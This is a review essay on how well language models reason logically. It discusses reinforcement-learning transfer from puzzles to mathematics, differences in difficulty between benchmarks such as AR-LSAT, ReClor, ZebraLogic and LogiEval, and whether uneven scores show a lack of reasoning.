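Jiang and Zhai tried both approaches on Qwen3.5-9B, using their problems about the order of people in a line. They left the relation "in front of/behind" out of training and used it as the new distribution. Three versions of supervised fine-tuning reached 100% on the relations in the training data, but on the new relation all three scored between 54.5% and 56.6% on both wordings, hardly better than the untrained model's 55.6% and 53.3%.

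After GRPO, the model scored 81.2% and 75.1%, about the same as Qwen3.5-27B without GRPO, which is three times its size. On twelve other relations absent from training, its accuracy on the original wording rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. It still failed on long lines. In lines of 256 or more people, its answers to the two wordings of "in front of/behind" problems agreed less often than chance would predict.

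This comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning transfers better in general. Jiang and Zhai point out that the training data and budgets differed. The GRPO reward also included a bonus for giving consistent answers to different wordings. They report whichever of two GRPO runs was more consistent on the twelve new relations, which makes the result look somewhat better than a typical run.

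Changing a prompt's layout can undo much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to teach small models tic-tac-toe. The best model scored 73% when the prompt described the board in words, but 44% when it drew the same board in text characters. On rotated or mirrored versions of a board, the model chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time.

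But the models had learned more than an answer format. When Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to use the required format, those models found the best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models.

### From small puzzles to larger ones

Reinforcement learning on short problems can help a model solve longer problems of the same kind. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a model trained on artificial problems of at most four steps generalised to harder ones. The tests included problems of up to 11 steps.

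In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven islanders. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight islanders rose from 1% to 67%. These puzzles differed from the training puzzles only in size, with the same rules and wording.

The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. Xie, Gao and colleagues concluded that it had developed abstract problem-solving methods instead of patterns specific to the puzzles. However, these gains are relative, and a rise from 4% to 9% would also be a 125% gain. The model's answers also grew from roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens during training. It may have learned to work through problems at greater length, which would help in mathematics even if nothing specific to logic carried over.

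### From logic puzzles to other subjects

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics more than with other logic puzzles, which suggests that it did not teach logic in general. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from one domain, and then tested each copy on all four domains. The table shows the gains in percentage points. "Mixed puzzles" covers 36 types of puzzle from another collection.

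| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Knights and knaves | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Mixed puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but it barely helped with other puzzles. After this training, the model scored 97.7% on knights and knaves and 6.2% on the mixed puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics, and that practice in any domain helped it use that knowledge. Puzzles were probably rarer in its earlier training, so it had less knowledge of them to use. They did not test this explanation.

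Part of the gain may also come from learning to give a readable answer. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11%. After training on knights and knaves, it scored 21.5%, still below guessing, so the 13-point gain need not reflect better reasoning about science. The scores also depend on the evaluation. For the model trained on mathematics, Yang and colleagues report 66.3% in the transfer experiment but 82.8% elsewhere in the paper.

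Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, looked for stronger evidence that puzzle training makes new mathematical problems solvable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on four types of grid puzzle, with no mathematics at this stage, and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right. This makes it easier to tell newly solvable problems from those the model could already solve occasionally.

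| Stage of training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16 |
| After imitating DeepSeek's puzzle solutions | 23 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29 |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36 |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the model in the second row. That model was trained on solutions from DeepSeek, a stronger model, so its gain may reflect DeepSeek's approach to solving problems as well as practice on puzzles.

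Maniparambil and colleagues divided the models' written mathematics into short segments and classified each one, for example as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier step. Before puzzle training, a solution had 2.8 segments on average and almost no checks. After the imitation stage it had 19.6, including four checks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened the sequences of calculations and checks but reduced tentative hypotheses by 70% and returns to earlier steps by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions brought both back towards their earlier levels.

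These changes suggest that the model carried over a way of working, which it could combine with mathematics it already knew. With only 100 problems, the overall rise from 16% to 36% is more than three standard errors if we treat the two results as separate samples. The differences of six or seven points between successive scores are only about one standard error each, so the evidence that puzzle training helped is much stronger than the evidence that any single stage did.

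## Harder datasets, and whether uneven scores show a lack of reasoning

Some datasets may be harder than others. A model that usually applies the rules of logic correctly but sometimes makes a mistake will score lower on problems that require more steps, even if its training covered them as well as problems with fewer steps. LSAT logic games, for example, require more steps than argument questions.

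### Searching for an order

In the AR-LSAT puzzle about the piano recital, five students can perform in 5! = 120 orders. The rules reduce this number step by step:

| Rule | Orders left |
|---|---|
| none | 120 |
| Ginny plays before Fernando | 60 |
| Kevin plays before Hakim and Juanita | 20 |
| Hakim plays right before or right after Fernando | 10 |
| Juanita plays before Ginny (added by one question) | 2 |

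The question that adds the last rule asks what could be true. In both remaining orders, Kevin plays first, Juanita second and Ginny third, and Fernando and Hakim take the last two places, so the correct option is that Fernando plays fourth. The other four options put somebody in a place that neither order allows.

A skilled solver still has to combine four rules and remember what each combination excludes, even without listing all 120 orders. Questions whose options are complete orders avoid this work, because checking each option against the rules is enough. Zhong and colleagues found that such questions make up only 15.6% of the test set.

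By contrast, a ReClor question that Yu and colleagues explain requires careful reading and some knowledge of logic, but no comparison of arrangements. The passage argues that if the purpose of laws is to make people happy, we have a basis for criticising them, so if that is not their purpose, we have no such basis. The test-taker has to name the flaw. The correct option is that the argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one, because "if A, then B" does not imply "if not A, then not B". The other options describe different flaws. Length does not account for the difference between the datasets, since an average question with its passage and options has roughly 150 words in AR-LSAT and 170 in ReClor.

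GPT-4 has trouble interpreting logic games as well as searching for their solutions. In *Logic-LM++*, Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2024) had GPT-4 translate problems into formal logic and left the search to a solver. This raised its score on the AR-LSAT logic games only from 33% to 46%. The solver could run 32% of the translations, compared with 99% on ProofWriter. About a third of the AR-LSAT translations that ran led to a wrong answer.

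### Why long chains of thought help with search

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore can't carry out a search of arbitrary length, in which each step depends on the previous result and the solver stops only when it reaches the goal. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit. For example, the model can write "Kevin, Juanita, Ginny", read it back and then try both endings.

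If this is right, written reasoning should matter less for argument questions than for ordering problems. When Ku switched off reasoning on 633 LSAT argument questions, GPT-5's score fell from 99.1% to 95.3% and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9% to 94.0%. The difference was larger on Jiang and Zhai's problems about people in a line, where GPT-5.4 scored 77% without reasoning and 98% with a little. This is only a rough comparison because the models and tests differ. Ku's questions include no logic games, which the LSAT dropped in August 2024.

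Writing out reasoning steps is not enough by itself to solve the harder datasets. In Kirtania and colleagues' tests, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score from 53% to 68% on ProofWriter, but only from 33% to 35% on AR-LSAT. In *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024), GPT-4 also scored 33% on 413 logic game questions, with worked solutions in the prompt. When Malik let the model reflect on its errors and try again, it reached 70% on a subset of 43 questions. Part of that gain could come from ruling out the first answer. A model that got 33% right and then guessed among the other four options on the questions it missed would reach about 50%.

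Reasoning models learn during training to check their work and backtrack without being prompted to, which probably explains why they improved so much more on AR-LSAT than on ReClor. They may also have trained on similar puzzles, or on AR-LSAT itself, which has been public since 2021.

### Puzzles that grow step by step

If search is the obstacle, accuracy should fall as the number of possibilities grows. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested this with 1,000 logic grid puzzles. In a small one, three people live in three houses, and each has a different drink and hobby. The clues include that Arnold is not in the first house and that the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the person who drinks milk. With *N* houses and *M* attributes, the number of possible grids is

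(*N*!)^*M*.

A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has (3!)³ = 216 possible arrangements, and the largest size, with six houses and six attributes, has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues also counted how often a logic solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack, because a large puzzle can be easy if its clues lead straight to the solution.

OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek R1 solved 78.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without the reasoning training those two received, solved 36.2%. Llama 3.1 405B solved 22.5% of the medium-sized puzzles, which have 1,000 to a million possible grids, but only 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. The prompt contained one solved example. o1's score is the best of three runs, which slightly favours it.

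Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent limits of current models. But they counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right, which makes accuracy fall steeply as puzzles grow, even when reasoning gets no worse. If a model fills each cell correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle with *n* cells with probability *qⁿ*. At *q* = 0.97, it would solve 89% of grids with 4 cells and 33% of grids with 36. The puzzles are also NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as they grow, so people and conventional programs would also need much more time for large ones.

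*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) drew more attention. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzle got harder.

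The models had to list every move, and *n* disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would write a perfect list in 36% of attempts. In a reply, Lawsen (2025) objected that the longest lists exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The shorter chains of thought are harder to explain this way, unless the models gave up because they expected the list to be too long.

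Later models' scores also decline, but on larger problems. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 failed on a third of the reworded problems about 2,048 people. But any reasoner with limited time and a small error rate will eventually fail as problems grow, so a decline doesn't show that a model wasn't reasoning on the smaller ones.

### Seven models with the same total

If difficulty alone explained the uneven scores, different models would score low on the same kinds of question. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* provides a test of this with its LogiEval dataset, which has 6,235 questions from the LSAT, the GMAT, civil service exams and other tests written for people. Seven reasoning models from 2025 scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall, but their scores on individual question formats differed far more.

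| Format | Questions | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 3,402 | 75.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 83.8 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Argument analysis | 1,354 | 81.2 (DeepSeek R1) | 89.9 (o4-mini) |
| Definition matching | 324 | 87.4 (o4-mini) | 96.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Situational judgement | 310 | 67.6 (QwQ-32B) | 77.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Syllogism | 308 | 51.9 (Grok 3) | 73.5 (QwQ-32B) |
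| Artificial language | 195 | 54.5 (QwQ-32B) | 91.7 (Grok 3) |
| Logical sequence | 135 | 83.5 (Qwen3-235B) | 95.2 (o4-mini) |
| Blood relations | 91 | 58.2 (Qwen3-235B) | 74.9 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Odd one out | 71 | 77.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 88.7 (Grok 3) |
| Essential part | 55 | 94.9 (QwQ-32B) | 100 (four models) |

Grok 3 scored 40 points higher on artificial languages, where the test-taker works out a code, than on syllogisms. QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 19 points lower on artificial languages than on syllogisms. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, and because they go in opposite directions, no single scale of difficulty can explain them. The models' training may have covered different formats, or the program that processed the replies may have extracted the wrong answer more often for one model than for another.

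The totals are not exact enough to rank the models. The paper breaks down the same answers by format and by type of reasoning. When weighted by the number of questions, DeepSeek R1's scores average 82.4% across formats but 79.4% across types. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst totals.

### Five comparisons with people

The LogiEval paper also reports that the models' errors did not follow human difficulty. It compares the share of people who answered correctly with the share of correct answers from models:

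| People correct (%) | Models correct |
|---|---|
| 18 | 6 of 7 |
| 31 | 0 of 7 |
| 41 | 7 of 7 |
| 63 | 0 of 7 |
| 85 | 7 of 7 |

Each row has seven answers, and the study tested seven models, so each row may represent a single question. If so, the comparison uses only five of more than 6,000 questions. The paper's significance tests treat the seven answers as independent, but models given the same confusing question can all make the same mistake. LogiEval includes human success rates for its questions, so a correlation across the whole dataset would be much stronger evidence.

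A wrong answer key could also be why every model missed a question. It could explain why only 31% of people got one of the questions "right". This explanation is less plausible for the question that 63% of people got right, unless somebody copied the official answer into the dataset incorrectly.

According to the paper, 18.3% of the questions were missed by all seven models, but its own scores show that the share can't exceed 14.5%. In each of the ten formats, the questions that every model missed can't outnumber those that the best model missed, and the best models' misses add up to 14.5% of all questions. Without an audit, we can't tell how many of the questions that every model missed are hard and how many have a wrong or debatable answer key. Labels can be debatable even in LogiEval's instructions to annotators, which give "all birds fly, therefore penguins fly" as an example of an invalid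 argument. It is invalid only if the reader may not add that penguins are birds.

The paper presents LogiEval-Hard, a subset of 1,617 questions, as evidence of failures that all models share. It contains the questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong in at least two of three attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38.0% on this subset, and the paper doesn't give detailed results for any other large model.

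The two models' errors do overlap. On textual entailment, Gemini got 72% of the questions in the subset wrong, but its score on the full dataset implies that it missed only about 6% of the other entailment questions. However, selecting the questions that one model missed picks up questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones. If 5% of all LogiEval's labels were wrong and the small model missed every one of those questions, they would make up 19% of LogiEval-Hard. Gemini's score on the subset's entailment questions, 28%, is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Either a misunderstanding shared by both models or wrong answer keys could produce such a score.

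### GLoRE's argument

In GLoRE, Liu and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. The principles of reasoning are the same in all the datasets.
2. Models' scores differ widely between the datasets.
3. People who have mastered a pattern of reasoning can apply it anywhere.
4. So models may be relying on superficial features instead of the correct reasoning.

The first premise is true of the rules of logic but not of the work needed to apply them, as the recital puzzle shows. The third has little support in GLoRE, whose human scores also vary widely. They come from different groups of people:

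| Dataset | People tested | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | three postgraduates, on 500 questions | 86 |
| Civil service questions from 2022 onwards | five co-authors of GLoRE, on 150 questions | 83 |
| ReClor | ten graduate students, on ten questions each | 63 |
| AR-LSAT | ten undergraduates without LSAT training, on nearly 100 questions | 60 |

Zhong and colleagues measured 59.7% on AR-LSAT, but Liu and colleagues list 56% for it in the April 2023 study. That study also lists 86% for LogiQA 2.0, the same figure Liu and colleagues had measured on the original LogiQA.

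These scores can't show that people generalise, because no group took more than one of the tests. We don't know, for example, how the postgraduates would have scored on ReClor. GLoRE also reports a "human ceiling", but it is no better as a standard. For LogiQA, it counts a question as correct if any one of the three postgraduates got it right, so it can be higher than any individual's score.

A defender of the argument can reply that the order of difficulty was different for GPT-4 than for people. People did worse on ReClor than on either set of civil service questions, while ReClor was GPT-4's best exam dataset. With GPT-4's April 2023 scores, though, the two orders agree on which dataset is harder in four of the six possible pairs, and AR-LSAT is the hardest in both. With GLoRE's higher AR-LSAT score for GPT-4, they agree in only two.

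The size of the gaps is a better argument. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%, people scored 51% on ReClor and 50% on AR-LSAT, while GPT-4 scored 83% and 17% in the April study. If the two groups of people were about equally able, AR-LSAT's games were no harder for them than ReClor's arguments, so something affected GPT-4 that did not affect people.

GPT-4's uneven scores may come from lacking a way to search for the answer, rather than from relying on superficial features. The students could take their time and try out arrangements, while the prompt asked GPT-4 for an answer letter. QwQ-32B, which can write pages of working, scored about equally well on both datasets, as we would expect if the lack of search was GPT-4's main limitation, though QwQ-32B was also trained differently.

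We can express the strength of GLoRE's argument as a ratio. Let *S* be the hypothesis that a model relies on superficial features, and *R* that it reasons but has trouble with some kinds of problem. Then

odds of *S* after seeing the gap = odds of *S* before × P(gap | *S*) / P(gap | *R*).

Suppose a large gap has a probability of 90% under *S* and 60% under *R*, and both hypotheses were equally likely at first. The gap then raises the probability of *S* from 50% to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but in general, uneven scores are weak evidence for superficial features as long as a model that reasons would probably have uneven scores too.

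### What would make the inference sound

To make a gap unlikely for a model that reasons, a study would have to remove the other causes of gaps:

- **Matched difficulty.** The two sets of problems should require about the same number of steps and the same amount of search. ZebraLogic's counts of possible grids and of contradictions would allow this for puzzles. Argument questions have no comparable measure, but human success rates can serve as a rough substitute.
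- **Fresh questions.** Both sets should be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise, a high score on the older set may come from memory.
- **Checked answer keys.** People should review at least the questions that all strong models miss, along with a random sample of the others. Reviewing only the missed questions would correct errors in the models' favour and leave the rest.
- **A human comparison.** The same people should answer both sets, with enough time and under conditions similar to the model's.

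Few studies come close to this, but Ku's meets the second condition for one set of questions. The April 2025 LSAT took place after the training data of all eight models ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, and the other five large models scored between 92% and 99%. All six scored within three points of their results on older exams, so there is little sign that memorization raised the older scores. But the test contains only argument and reading comprehension questions, and scores this high leave little room for a gap.

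If a gap remained after all four checks, it would show that some feature other than difficulty affects a model's answers, but not how the model reaches them. Researchers would still have to vary the suspected feature by itself, as Zhang and colleagues did with the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

### Consistency, achievement and the steps in between

Whether uneven scores count against reasoning also depends on how reasoning is defined. Some researchers hold that a model reasons robustly only if its answers stay the same when irrelevant details change. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines reasoning failures broadly, including performance that looks adequate but changes with minor variations in the task. By this standard, a high average score is not enough, because a user can't know which wording will produce an error.

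People don't fully meet this standard either. Song and colleagues trace many of the models' failures to biases that people share, such as being swayed by how a question is framed or whether its content is familiar. If every such inconsistency proved a lack of reasoning, people would lack it too. The standard makes more sense as a matter of degree, and by that measure some models do well. When Ku shuffled the answer options of 1,037 LSAT questions, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on five of them, while a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 switched on 308.

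Others judge models by the hardest things they can do. Ku concludes from the perfect LSAT score that the highest level of reasoning the exam measures is no longer exclusive to people. A stronger example is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On this view, failures on easier problems show that a model is unreliable, not that it can't reason, just as a mathematician's arithmetic mistakes don't cast doubt on a correct proof.

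Nwadike and colleagues do not accept high or stable scores as sufficient evidence of reasoning. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps and distinguish it from recalling a text and from choosing an answer by association. Datasets mix these, and they cite ReClor questions as examples of both association and reasoning. They therefore want researchers to check whether a model's written steps are valid and whether those steps actually led to the answer.

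Ku's study suggests how much such checks might add. It graded the small DeepSeek model's reasoning on 209 questions against official explanations of why each option is right or wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning averaged 0.89 when the answer was correct and 0.47 when it was wrong. Correct answers usually came with mostly sound reasoning, even though the model got only a little over half of the LSAT questions right. The grades don't show whether the written reasoning produced the answers.

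The disagreement arises partly because some claims are about whether a model can reason and others are about how reliably it does. One impressive result can show that a model is able to reason, but it is little evidence of how often the model will do so on other problems, so an inconsistent model may be able to reason and still be unsafe to rely on.
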